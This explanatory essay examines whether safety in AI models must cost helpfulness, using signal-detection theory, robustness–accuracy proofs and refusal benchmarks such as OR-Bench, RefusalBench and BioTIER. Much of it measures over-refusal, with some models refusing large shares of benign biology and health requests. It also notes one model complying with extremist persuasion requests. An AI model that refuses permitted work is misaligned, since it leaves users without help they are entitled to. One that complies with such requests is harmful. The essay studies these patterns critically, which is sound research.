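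The two figures are also among the most extreme of several hundred. If three equally good models each got 60% of a 100-question slice right, with independent errors, the gap between one model and the average of the other two would have a standard error of about 6 points. Across 300 such slices, the largest lead would be about 17 points by luck alone. Luck probably explains less than 17 points here, because the real models answered the same questions and the slices overlap. Moayeri and colleagues also raised accuracy by about 3% on held-out questions by sending each one to the model with the best record on the skills it required, so the models did have different strengths, even if the most extreme gaps overstate them.

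Comparing the models with their earlier versions suggests how the law gap arose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 3 Opus by nearly 50% on many legal skills, and OpenAI's models also made their largest gains in law. Gemini 1.5 Pro did not improve on its predecessor at understanding legal procedures. Gemini could therefore have fallen behind in law without getting worse at it, and for reasons unrelated to its progress in science. Moayeri and colleagues don't explain the differences because they couldn't see how the developers had trained the models.

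### From a contrast to a trade-off

The first sign of a trade-off to look for is an absolute drop in a score. If Claude's mathematics scores had fallen as its coding scores rose, there would have been reason to suspect a trade-off between them. A score that rises more slowly than the average gives no such reason. A negative correlation between raw scores among models of similar date and size would also suggest a trade-off, though selection could produce that correlation too.

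To test the cause, a developer could then train several copies of one base model on the same total number of examples, varying only the share devoted to coding. If mathematics performance fell as the coding share rose, the two skills would trade off under that training recipe.

But the fall might come only from having fewer mathematics examples. To test this, the developer could keep the mathematics training fixed and add coding examples, then compare the result with a run that adds the same amount of unrelated text instead. If mathematics falls further with the coding examples than with the unrelated text, training on coding is interfering with it. If it doesn't, the original fall came only from splitting a limited training budget, and a larger budget would allow both abilities to improve.

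## When is a trade-off unavoidable?

A training experiment can show that two abilities conflict under one training recipe. To show that no recipe could avoid the conflict, a researcher needs an argument that covers every possible model. Such an argument might start from a model's imperfect ability to tell two kinds of case apart, from a limited resource that two abilities share, or from definitions that require opposite answers to the same case. Researchers have also published proofs that increasing robustness lowers accuracy, that it need not, and about how altering a language model's internal activity to make it safer affects its helpfulness. These proofs don't contradict one another, because they rest on different assumptions.

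### A threshold on imperfect discrimination

Suppose a model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses when the score exceeds a threshold t. Harmful requests get higher scores on average, but the two groups overlap. Let both follow bell curves (normal distributions) with a standard deviation of 1, with the harmless requests centred on 0 and the harmful ones on d. The distance d then measures the model's discrimination, meaning how well it tells the two groups apart. This is the standard model of signal detection theory, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses to study when language models act. The model refuses these shares of the requests:

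harmful: Φ(d − t)

harmless: Φ(−t)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Refusing 95% of harmful requests requires t = d − 1.645, so the model also refuses a share Φ(1.645 − d) of the harmless ones. The table gives this share for three targets.

| d | Harmless refused if the model refuses 90% of harmful | 95% of harmful | 99% of harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| 2 | 24% | 36% | 63% |
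| 3 | 4% | 9% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 1% | 5% |

Within a row, d is fixed, so the model can refuse more harmful requests only by refusing more harmless ones. For these two curves, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no rule using the same suspicion score can do better than a simple threshold. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) cites the lemma as the source of optimal trade-offs for a single test.

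But d, which measures how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, can differ between models. A model with d = 3 that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 9% of harmless ones does better on both than a model with d = 2 that refuses 90% and 24%. If all the models in a panel had the same d but different thresholds, they would show a perfect trade-off between refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. Adding one model with a much higher d would show that the others could improve on both.

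Researchers can estimate d, and the model's readiness to refuse, from the share H of harmful requests and the share F of harmless requests that it refuses. With z as the inverse of Φ,

d = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The criterion c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two curves. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same formulas to models that accept images and calls c the refusal threshold, where a lower c means more refusals.

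Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. The models differed widely in d, but changing the prompt mainly changed c. On average, c was 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models differed in this direction. More detailed prompts also lowered c, but d stayed at about 2.4. For a model with d = 2.37, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 raises refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 81% and of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. To refuse 95% of the harmful requests, the same model would have to refuse 23% of the harmless ones.

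These numbers depend on the bell curves having equal spread, which Gupta and Tanwisuth assumed but did not test by sweeping the threshold. They also depend on how hard the requests are, and the three frontier models in the study answered only 28 to 30 requests per prompt. But the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the curves' shape, because lowering a threshold can never reduce either kind of refusal.

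A model that receives only the text of a request cannot fully separate harmful requests from harmless ones, because a student and a poisoner may type the same question about a toxin. Suppose that such shared questions make up 10% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, with each question equally common in both groups. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests can answer at most half of the shared questions, so it must refuse at least 5% of all harmless requests. This trade-off is fundamental for models that receive only the text. Evidence about who the user is, or an answer to a follow-up question about the purpose, can reduce it.

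### A budget that two abilities share

Two abilities can also compete for a limited supply of parameters, data or training time. This kind of trade-off is recipe-bound because a larger budget relaxes it. It has no practical effect if both abilities level off before the budget runs out.

A claim of this kind should therefore name the scarce resource. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, looked for it in image classifiers that resist attack. A robust network had enough parameters to classify almost every training image correctly even under attack, so parameters were not the scarce resource. The network performed much worse on new images.

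Researchers measured the effect of data by training networks on parts of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, while keeping total computation constant. Each doubling of the data raised certified robust accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's answer is correct and mathematically guaranteed to stay the same under any small change to the image. Adding computation without adding data helped far less, so data was the main constraint.

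One design reached 93.2% ordinary accuracy or 61.7% certified robust accuracy, depending only on the loss used in training. If each doubling of the data adds 5 points, closing that gap would take more than six doublings, or about 80 times as much data. The true figure is probably higher, because the gains shrink as accuracy approaches 100%.

### Definitions that conflict on the same case

Some trade-offs follow from definitions. A classifier is robust at an image if it gives the correct label to every version of that image within some distance ε. Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are less than 2ε apart. The image halfway between them is then within ε of both, so a classifier that was robust at both pictures would have to label it both a cat and a dog. No training method can produce such a classifier, although a classifier can still label the two original pictures correctly.

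A conflict of this kind lowers the maximum robust accuracy only in proportion to how common the conflicting cases are. If 2% of the images belong to such pairs, any classifier must fail on at least one image in each pair, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed 99%, but the conflict does not limit accuracy on the other 98% of the images.

Changing the definition of a goal can also remove the conflict. Gupta and Tanwisuth sorted responses into six types, including clarifying questions and "safe help", such as offering a harmless alternative. Safe help gets no credit for helpfulness if a benchmark counts only full answers as helpful, but it can count as both helpful and harmless under a broader definition. Experiments on models can't settle which definition to use, because that depends on what people want from the model.

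### A task where robustness must cost accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) contains the best-known proof of a trade-off in machine learning. It constructs a simple classification task and proves that no classifier can do well on both robustness and accuracy, the same pair as in the 18-classifier study.

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It also has one strong feature, which equals y in 95% of examples and −y in the rest, and a large number k of weak features. Each weak feature is a random draw from a bell curve with mean ηy and a standard deviation of 1, where η is small. With k = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the argument runs as follows:

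1. One weak feature is almost useless, because its sign matches the label only 51% of the time.
2. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of just 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.
3. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 shifts each weak feature towards the wrong label. The average now has a mean of −0.03y and points to the wrong label 99.9% of the time.
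4. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't hide its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

A classifier can therefore have 99.9% accuracy and almost no robustness, or 95% of both. The theorem rules out anything much better. If the strong feature is right with probability p, and a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

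robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

For p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% ordinary accuracy has at most 76%.

The factor of 19 arises because the attack makes common examples look like rare ones. In 95% of examples, the strong feature is correct. The attack reverses the weak features of such an example, so it looks exactly like an unattacked example of the opposite label whose strong feature is misleading. Those misleading examples make up 5% of the unattacked data. A classifier with 99% accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong, so it must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of these cases. Because the attacked examples look the same, it follows the weak features equally often there, where they are wrong. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of the 95%, which is 19%.

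The result covers every classifier, regardless of its size or how much data it learns from, so the trade-off is fundamental on this task. But the theorem doesn't show that photographs or chatbot requests resemble the task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, states the result with the proper scope, beginning it with "There are distributions where".

Tsipras and colleagues looked for signs of the same mechanism in real data. In a simple classifier of handwritten digits, ordinary training gave some weight even to weakly informative features, while adversarial training dropped them. Adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly for the digits, but reduced it when there were many. These results fit their explanation but don't prove that real images impose the same limit.

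### Image collections with well-separated classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that real image collections differ from the invented task. They measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then compared the smallest such distance with the size of attack that researchers usually test.

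| Collection | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

After a few duplicated or very noisy images are removed from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the classes in every dataset are at least three times the attack size apart. Labels can conflict only if classes are less than twice the attack size apart.

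They also proved that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose that any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart, and that the classifier chooses the class of the nearest image. An attacker who moves an image by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class. It was at least 2r from every other class, so it is still more than r from all of them, and the classifier's answer doesn't change. The theorem doesn't apply to the invented task because its bell curves never reach zero, so its classes overlap.

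The weak point is that the theorem requires every possible cat picture to be far from every possible dog picture, but the measurements cover only the pictures in the collections. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, even samples from overlapping classes lie far apart. If someone drew 50,000 examples from the invented task with its 10,000 weak features, the closest two with opposite labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 on some feature, over 60 times the attack size of 0.06. The sample would pass the separation test, even though the trade-off on that task is certain. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish perfect accuracy and robustness on all possible images.

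Human vision is better evidence that both goals are attainable. Prach and Lampert point out that it is usually accurate and that small changes to a picture don't affect it. Tsipras and colleagues had already answered this argument by noting that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use faint features that people ignore. The human example therefore shows that high accuracy and high robustness are compatible, but not whether the last few points of accuracy depend on fragile features.

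Yang and colleagues' remaining evidence concerns training. On CIFAR-10, a network with adversarial training classified 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 44% of attacked test images, so its resistance to attacks generalised poorly. They then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it relies less on memorised details. With one robust training method on SVHN, dropout raised ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%, so at least part of the earlier loss came from the training method. Ordinary accuracy was still below the 96.7% that an ordinary network with dropout reached.

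### A robust classifier that exists but is too hard to learn

Prach and Lampert's result falls between the other two. They proved that for one family of tasks, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier always exists and an accurate one is easy to find, but no learning method can find a robust one from the available data.

Each example has m − 1 large features, each +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. A secret rule, as arbitrary as a list of coin flips, assigns a label to every combination of the large features. The sign of the tiny feature always equals the label, so a classifier that uses it is 100% accurate, but an attacker can erase it with a tiny change to the input. A robust classifier has to use the large features instead. Because the rule has no pattern, that classifier does no better than chance on combinations missing from its training data.

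For n training examples, the proof uses m = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 features. With 50,000 examples, that gives 23 features and 2²² (about 4.2 million) combinations. The training data cover at most 1.2% of them. On the rest, any method does no better than a coin flip, so its robust accuracy averages less than 51% across the family of tasks.

Anyone with that much data faces this trade-off, even though the attainable set contains a classifier perfect on both measures. A second theorem shows that enough data would always solve the problem if a robust classifier exists, but the amount needed can grow exponentially with the number of features.

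Real images share part of this structure. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions along which CIFAR-10 pictures vary most. Only about 2% of the variation remained, but an ordinary network could classify 85% of test pictures from it. In another experiment, they kept the 16 strongest directions and all those after the first 512. An ordinary network reached 86% accuracy on these pictures, but robust training reached only 35% robust accuracy. Faint patterns in the images are very informative, but a robust classifier can't rely on them. Unlike the secret rule, real pictures also have patterns in their larger features, and learning from those patterns takes far less than an exponential amount of data.

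### Robustness and accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have continued to move the frontier outward, usually by small steps. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found that weakening the attacks on training images near the border between two classes improved ordinary accuracy and hardly affected robustness. They built this into a method called RAAT and compared it with earlier methods on CIFAR-10, using the same network design. ReBAT, from 2023, scored 82.1% on ordinary images and 50.7% under attack. RPAT, from 2025, improved both scores, to 82.3% and 50.8%, and RAAT improved them again, to 82.8% and 51.7%. But a 2021 method that scored 84.1% and 49.8% still had higher ordinary accuracy than all three, so RAAT extends the frontier without beating every earlier method on both measures.

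Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, still describe the trade-off as persistent. They found that 5% of a network's parameters received about two-thirds of the training signal from attacked images. Updating only about 5% of the parameters gave robustness close to that of full adversarial training, and higher robustness on one network. Leaving the rest unchanged also preserved more of what the network had learned from ordinary images.

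Robust networks are still much less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel lists a typical ordinary network of about the size used in the RAAT comparison at 93.0% on CIFAR-10, roughly 10 points above RAAT. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's survey of 186 models scored 93.6% on ordinary images and 75.3% under attack, while the best ordinary network scored 99.5%. On ImageNet, the gap between each year's average robust network and the best ordinary one fell from 25 points in 2019 to about 14 in 2024. Some of that progress came from better architectures rather than better defences, and the newest robust network in the survey dates from 2024.

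Current training methods still have this trade-off, though it has shrunk. No one has proved that it must remain for natural images, and no trained network has avoided it against strong attacks. Based on the mathematics, the obstacle is more likely to be the size of the data than a contradiction between the two goals.

### A proof about steering language models

The proof most relevant to the debate about safe and helpful chatbots concerns steering, which means adding a vector to the numbers inside a model's layers while it produces an answer. Researchers find the vector by comparing the model's internal activity in opposite cases, such as harmful and harmless responses, and multiply it by a strength r.

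Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, bounded the effect of r on two quantities. Alignment, B, is the probability of a well-behaved answer minus the probability of a badly behaved one, so it runs from −1 to +1. Helpfulness, P, is the probability of the correct answer to an unrelated question. If B₀ and P₀ are the values before steering, the bounds have this form:

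B ≥ tanh(g·r + arctanh B₀)

P ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) · a · (1 + b²r²/2)]

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to +1. The constants g and b measure how strongly steering affects good behaviour and unrelated answers, and a, which is at most 1, measures how tight the second bound is. For example, take B₀ = −0.5, P₀ = 0.8, g = 1, b = 0.5 and the tightest case, a = 1:

| Steering strength r | Alignment at least | Helpfulness at most |
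|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| 2.5 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

Alignment at first rises roughly in proportion to r, while helpfulness falls in proportion to r². A little steering therefore buys a lot of alignment cheaply, and heavy steering mostly damages the model. The difference comes from three assumptions:

- The change in the model's final layer is proportional to r.
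- That change always favours well-behaved answers over badly behaved ones, by at least a fixed margin. The effect on alignment therefore accumulates in one direction.
- On unrelated questions, the change is random. It raises the scores of some wrong answers and lowers those of others, so the effects proportional to r cancel. The model turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which makes the increases outweigh the decreases by an amount proportional to r².

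Wolf and colleagues checked these assumptions on two versions of Llama 2 13B. The final layer did change in proportion to r when r was small, and the changes to unrelated answers looked like random noise. Steering with r = 2.5 was enough to turn clearly negative alignment scores positive, with a modest loss on MMLU questions. The curves had the predicted shapes, but the constants fitted less well. The alignment curves implied values of g between 0.5 and 3, while direct measurement of the final layer gave 0.1 to 0.3.

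The second bound is also weaker than the measured curves suggest. It falls below P₀ only when a(1 + b²r²/2) exceeds 1. With a at about 0.45, near the top of the reported estimates, and b between 0.33 and 0.66, the steering strength r must exceed a threshold between 2.4 and 4.7, depending on b. Below that threshold, the theorem does not rule out zero loss. It also holds only with some probability, which is about 80% if ten candidate answers matter.

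The theorem's most important assumption is that steering disturbs unrelated answers at random. This need not be true of training, because a developer can penalise wrong answers to unrelated questions while teaching the model to behave well. Wolf and colleagues' proof therefore applies only to steering. They say that fine-tuning, further training of a finished model, need not create these random errors and so has an advantage in preserving helpfulness.

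### What a proof binds

To prove that a trade-off is unavoidable, a theorem must set a lower bound above zero on the loss. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) includes a theorem that sets only an upper bound. It shows that when fine-tuning keeps a model's parameters within a set distance of a safe model's, the resulting loss of safety is at most a constant times that distance. A model that lost no safety would also satisfy this bound.

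The theorem by Tsipras and colleagues proves that a trade-off is unavoidable for every classifier, but only on data with a particular structure. The threshold model shows the same for every rule that uses the same evidence, but a model with better evidence is not bound by that trade-off. A proof that no language model can be both helpful and harmless would need a fact about the requests, such as how often people with opposite intentions send identical words and nothing else distinguishes them. That frequency would also determine the size of the unavoidable loss, and none of these proofs provides it.

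## Do safer released models refuse more harmless requests?

The claim that safe chatbots must be less helpful has no proof and rests largely on comparisons of released models. The best-known comparison is *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), which tested 32 models on toxic requests and on harmless requests that sound alarming. Models that refused more toxic requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This positive correlation describes a trade-off because refusing a harmless request (over-refusal) is a fault.

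### Writing harmless requests that sound harmful

Ordinary questions rarely make a model refuse, so Cui and colleagues needed a large supply of borderline ones. They produced them in three steps:

1. They asked Mixtral 8x7B, a downloadable model with few safety restrictions, for about 2,000 toxic requests in each of ten categories, such as violence, privacy and self-harm.
2. The same model rewrote each toxic request as five that should be safe to answer but might still trigger a refusal. One example in its instructions turned a question about breaking into a house into one from a person who had lost their own keys.
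3. GPT-4-turbo, Llama-3-70b and Gemini-1.5-pro voted on whether each rewrite was safe. If they voted against it, a model without safety training answered it, and the rewrite stayed in if the judges found the answer harmless.

This produced 80,000 harmless prompts, such as a question about which motorcycle tricks could cause serious injury if done wrong. Newer models answered nearly all of these, so Cui and colleagues also built a hard set of about 1,000 prompts that at least three large models had refused. They added 600 toxic prompts, including a request for a tear gas grenade tutorial, to check that a model still refuses what it should.

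The 32 models came from 8 families and 6 developers, and ran without a system prompt. For the hard and toxic sets, GPT-4 classified each response as a refusal or not. A response that only suggested an alternative counted as a refusal.

The labels are mostly sound, but they depend on a judgement about what counts as harmful. Two experts who reviewed the hard set flagged 2.9% of it. Cui and colleagues tried Claude-3-opus as a judge but left it out because it labelled many more prompts toxic and agreed with Llama-3-70b only 56% of the time. One supposedly harmless prompt asks for misleading information about marginalised communities "that I should be aware of". Some of Claude's over-refusal on this test therefore reflects a different policy on what counts as harmful.

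### What the 0.89 consists of

Cui and colleagues conclude that "most models simply trade over-refusal for safety". They don't call the trade-off fundamental, and they urge developers to build models that escape it. These are their results for 11 of the models, together with the discrimination d that the threshold model gives for each pair of rates:

| Model | Toxic refused | Hard harmless refused | d |
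|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3-haiku | 99.7% | 96.2% | 1.0 |
| Llama-2-70b | 99.7% | 96.0% | 1.0 |
| Claude-3-opus | 98.1% | 91.0% | 0.7 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 99.4% | 88.0% | 1.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, March 2023 | 94.7% | 57.4% | 1.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, June 2023 | 92.1% | 38.4% | 1.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, January 2024 | 62.1% | 12.7% | 1.4 |
| Mistral-large | 72.8% | 9.7% | 1.9 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 97.0% | 43.8% | 2.0 |
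| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.0% | 3.0% | 2.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 12.7% | 3.0 |

The older Claude models are at the strict end and the Mistral models are near the permissive end. The 32 models come from only six developers, so they amount to far fewer than 32 independent cases. Still, a few company policies don't account for the whole correlation, which is 0.86 without Anthropic's and Mistral's models and 0.85 after subtracting each developer's average rank. Slightly less than half of the shared variation in the ranks is between developers. The pattern also appears within companies, though not all of them. Google's six models rank in exactly the same order on both measures, while the correlation among OpenAI's seven is only about 0.3.

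The correlation with toxic refusals is also 0.89 on the full set of 80,000 prompts, which doesn't depend on earlier refusals, so the way Cui and colleagues chose the hard set didn't create it either. They picked prompts that models had already refused, which inflates the refusal rates. Claude-3-opus refused 91% of the hard set but only 9% of the full set. The full-set correlation covers the 20 models with results on that set, which include none of the GPT-4 models.

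Shifts in the refusal threshold explain much of the pattern. Between March 2023 and January 2024, GPT-3.5-turbo's refusal rate fell from 57% to 13% on the hard harmless prompts and from 95% to 62% on toxic prompts. Its d barely changed, so OpenAI had made the model more permissive but no better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

Cui and colleagues also moved the threshold themselves, by giving the January 2024 version the safety instructions that Meta wrote for Llama 2. Refusals of toxic prompts rose by about 35 points and refusals of harmless ones by about 55, which again gives a d of about 1.4. This matches Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that system prompts mostly change the threshold. The trade-off was better for Mistral-large, whose refusals rose by about 20 points on toxic prompts and about 10 points on harmless ones with the same instructions.

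However, the models differ in discrimination. GPT-4-turbo refused exactly as many harmless prompts as the last GPT-3.5-turbo, but 34 points more of the toxic ones. Its score may be inflated, since it helped decide which prompts were harmless. But Llama-3-70b and Gemini-1.5-pro were judges too, and their d was only 1.1 and 1.3. Claude-3.5-Sonnet had less than half the over-refusal of Claude-3-opus and refused only about one point fewer of the toxic prompts. The larger Llama 3.1 models were also off the line, at its permissive end.

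So the correlation of 0.89 mostly reflects how cautious developers chose to be when most models were bad at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. By mid-2024, some developers had models that were much better at this.

### Nine models that refuse what is clearly dangerous

A 2026 test of biology requests seems to break the link altogether. On the leaderboard of Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, nine models refuse at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts, yet their refusals of benign prompts range from 3% to 91%:

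| Model | Clearly dangerous refused | Dual-use refused | Benign refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 82% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 88% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 95% | 91% |

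*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and reports on 19 models, including all of these except Opus 4.8, which joined the leaderboard later. It uses 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ only in the target. In one task, the model must design a protein that binds tightly to EGFR, a human protein (benign), to a tuberculosis protein (borderline) or to a bacterial toxin (dual-use). Each model responded to every prompt five times, and a panel of three other models classified the responses.

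Matching the tasks this way is a strength because if a model refuses the toxin version and answers the EGFR version, the target must be the reason.

The column for clearly dangerous prompts is weaker evidence because it is based on a separate set of only 15 prompts. Each is a request for actionable help in making something more harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose. For a model that refused all 75 attempts, Weidener and colleagues give a 95% interval of 95.1% to 100%, but they treat the five answers to each prompt as independent cases. If each prompt counted as one case, the interval would start at about 78%.

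These prompts are also the easiest to recognise. The nine models can all spot flagrant requests, but they may differ in how safely they handle subtler ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17% of the dual-use prompts, while every Claude model refused all of them. It isn't obvious which refusal rate is better, because the dual-use prompts have a legitimate research purpose, and a protein that binds a toxin might serve as an antidote.

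Weidener and colleagues interpret the results for Claude as reflecting the whole system through which customers reach it, not just the model, because Anthropic's refusals on the dangerous prompts arrived as content-filter messages from its service, and 99.8% of its refusals in the main test cited safety policy. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, benign refusals rose from 33% to 77%, while dual-use refusals stayed at 100%, so the test showed no measurable gain in safety. Opus 4.8 reversed about half of the increase in benign refusals. Applied Scientific Intelligence had replaced two of the three judges by then, but that should matter little for answers that a filter had already blocked.

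Despite the wide range among the nine, the models that refuse more dangerous prompts still tend to refuse more benign ones. Across the paper's 19 models, the rank correlation is about 0.82, nearly as strong as in OR-Bench. The correlation is high because none of these models refuses many benign prompts while answering the clearly dangerous ones, and nobody would want to build such a model. But Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show that a model can refuse the clearly dangerous prompts on this test and still answer nearly all the benign ones.

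### The cost at the strict end

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger biology test that found a narrower trade-off. The researchers gave 52 models two sets of questions: 398 high-risk ones that models shouldn't answer for general users, and 144 benign ones that they should answer for everyone. Most models answered over 98% of the benign questions, but refusal rates on the high-risk ones ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

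Only Claude models refused more than 90% of the high-risk questions, and all of those models answered fewer than 90% of the benign ones. Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 73.3% of the high-risk questions and answered at least about 98% of the benign ones. Under the threshold model, discrimination (d) is about 2.5 for Sonnet 4.6 and at least 2.7 for GPT-5.4. If d is 2.7 for GPT-5.4 and its threshold were changed so that it refused as many high-risk questions as Sonnet 4.6, it would refuse about 18% of the benign questions, not far from Sonnet's 24%. The two companies' models seem to differ more in threshold than in discrimination.

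The remaining errors give some reason to think that both scores could rise. The benign questions that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 refused were mostly about subjects close to the boundary between benign and high-risk, such as biosafety and the history of bioweapons, and a clearer boundary would help with these. Among the four strictest models, a single theme accounted for 42–45% of the high-risk questions they answered. Anthropic could fix that gap without making the models stricter on other subjects.

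Marshall and colleagues tested four models a second time in July 2026, with the same prompts and grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of high-risk questions, up from 45.5% in the first run weeks earlier, apparently because Google had since switched on a filter outside the model. Its results on benign questions changed by no more than about 2 points. Marshall and colleagues take this as evidence that models can become safer without becoming less useful.

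The evidence is weaker than it looks because moving the threshold through this range barely changes benign refusals. For a model with a d of 2.7, the same rise in high-risk refusals would increase benign refusals only from about 0.2% to 1.9%. Gemini could therefore have moved along the old curve without a noticeable change in its benign score. Over the same period, high-risk refusals fell by 15 points for GPT-5.5 and 12 points for Grok 4.20, and their benign scores hardly changed either. Tightening the threshold adds many benign refusals only near the strict end of the curve, where Claude is.

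The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a more recent example from the part of the curve where safety gains add few refusals of harmless requests. It reports that Beam refused 64.6% of BioTIER's high-risk questions, the second-highest rate of 13 models, and answered 97.2% of the benign ones. The other 12 models answered between 97.7% and 100% of the benign questions.

Over-refusal also varies greatly by task. Kimi K2.6 refused 91% of the benign protein-design tasks in RefusalBench, but at most about 2% of the benign questions in BioTIER and under 30% of the high-risk ones. GPT-5.5 refused 58% of the benign design tasks and almost none of BioTIER's benign questions. A single over-refusal rate for a model, or a single point on a plot, doesn't show these differences.

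### Health questions and extremist persuasion

*Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same tension in health. It tested 30 models on 31,920 benign prompts near the boundary of what is safe, on subjects such as self-harm and medical misinformation. Models optimised for safety often refused up to 80% of the hardest benign prompts, while specialised medical models often sacrificed safety for usefulness. Large frontier models, including GPT-5, refused more of these prompts than some smaller models did. As with OR-Bench's hard set, the prompts were chosen to be near the boundary, so the 80% figure would greatly overstate refusals in ordinary use.

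The benchmark also scores what its designers call "safe completion". This is close to Gupta and Tanwisuth's "safe help", which means giving useful general guidance on a borderline question without the details that could do harm.

Newer models are not always safer. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked recent models to write persuasive material on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. The research organisation FAR.AI published the results in February. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had improved to almost no compliance, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request without a jailbreak. The tests covered only harmful requests, so they don't show whether GPT and Claude also refuse more harmless requests than before.

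Gemini had meanwhile become stricter about biology. On BioTIER, the Gemini 2.5 models refused about 9–12% of high-risk questions, and the Gemini 3 series refused about 45–54% in its first runs. A developer can make a model stricter about one kind of request while it is lenient about another, so it is hard to describe such changes on a single scale from safety to helpfulness.

### What developers report about their 2026 models

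A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. Several from 2026 describe improvement in both handling harmful requests safely and helping with legitimate ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots these two measures against each other and reports that GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in both. In OpenAI's adversarial test of cybersecurity requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed ones, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

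Astra therefore appears to have moved off its predecessors' line. But the tests favour new models, because OpenAI built its main safety benchmark around cases its existing models handled badly and generated its fixed set of jailbreak prompts by attacking earlier models. A new model that makes just as many mistakes as an old one, but on different requests, will still do better on a test made from the old one's mistakes. Half of the jailbreak prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which guards against memorised defences but not against this kind of selection.

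No one can place Astra on the OR-Bench plot either. OpenAI replaced its older standard tests because recent models had nearly reached the top score, and it warns against comparing scores between system cards. It also scores whether a response is safe, which fits a training method it introduced with GPT-5, while OR-Bench scored whether the model refused. A response that declines the dangerous part of a request and offers a safe alternative succeeds on OpenAI's measure, but it would count as over-refusal on OR-Bench if the request came from the benchmark's harmless set.

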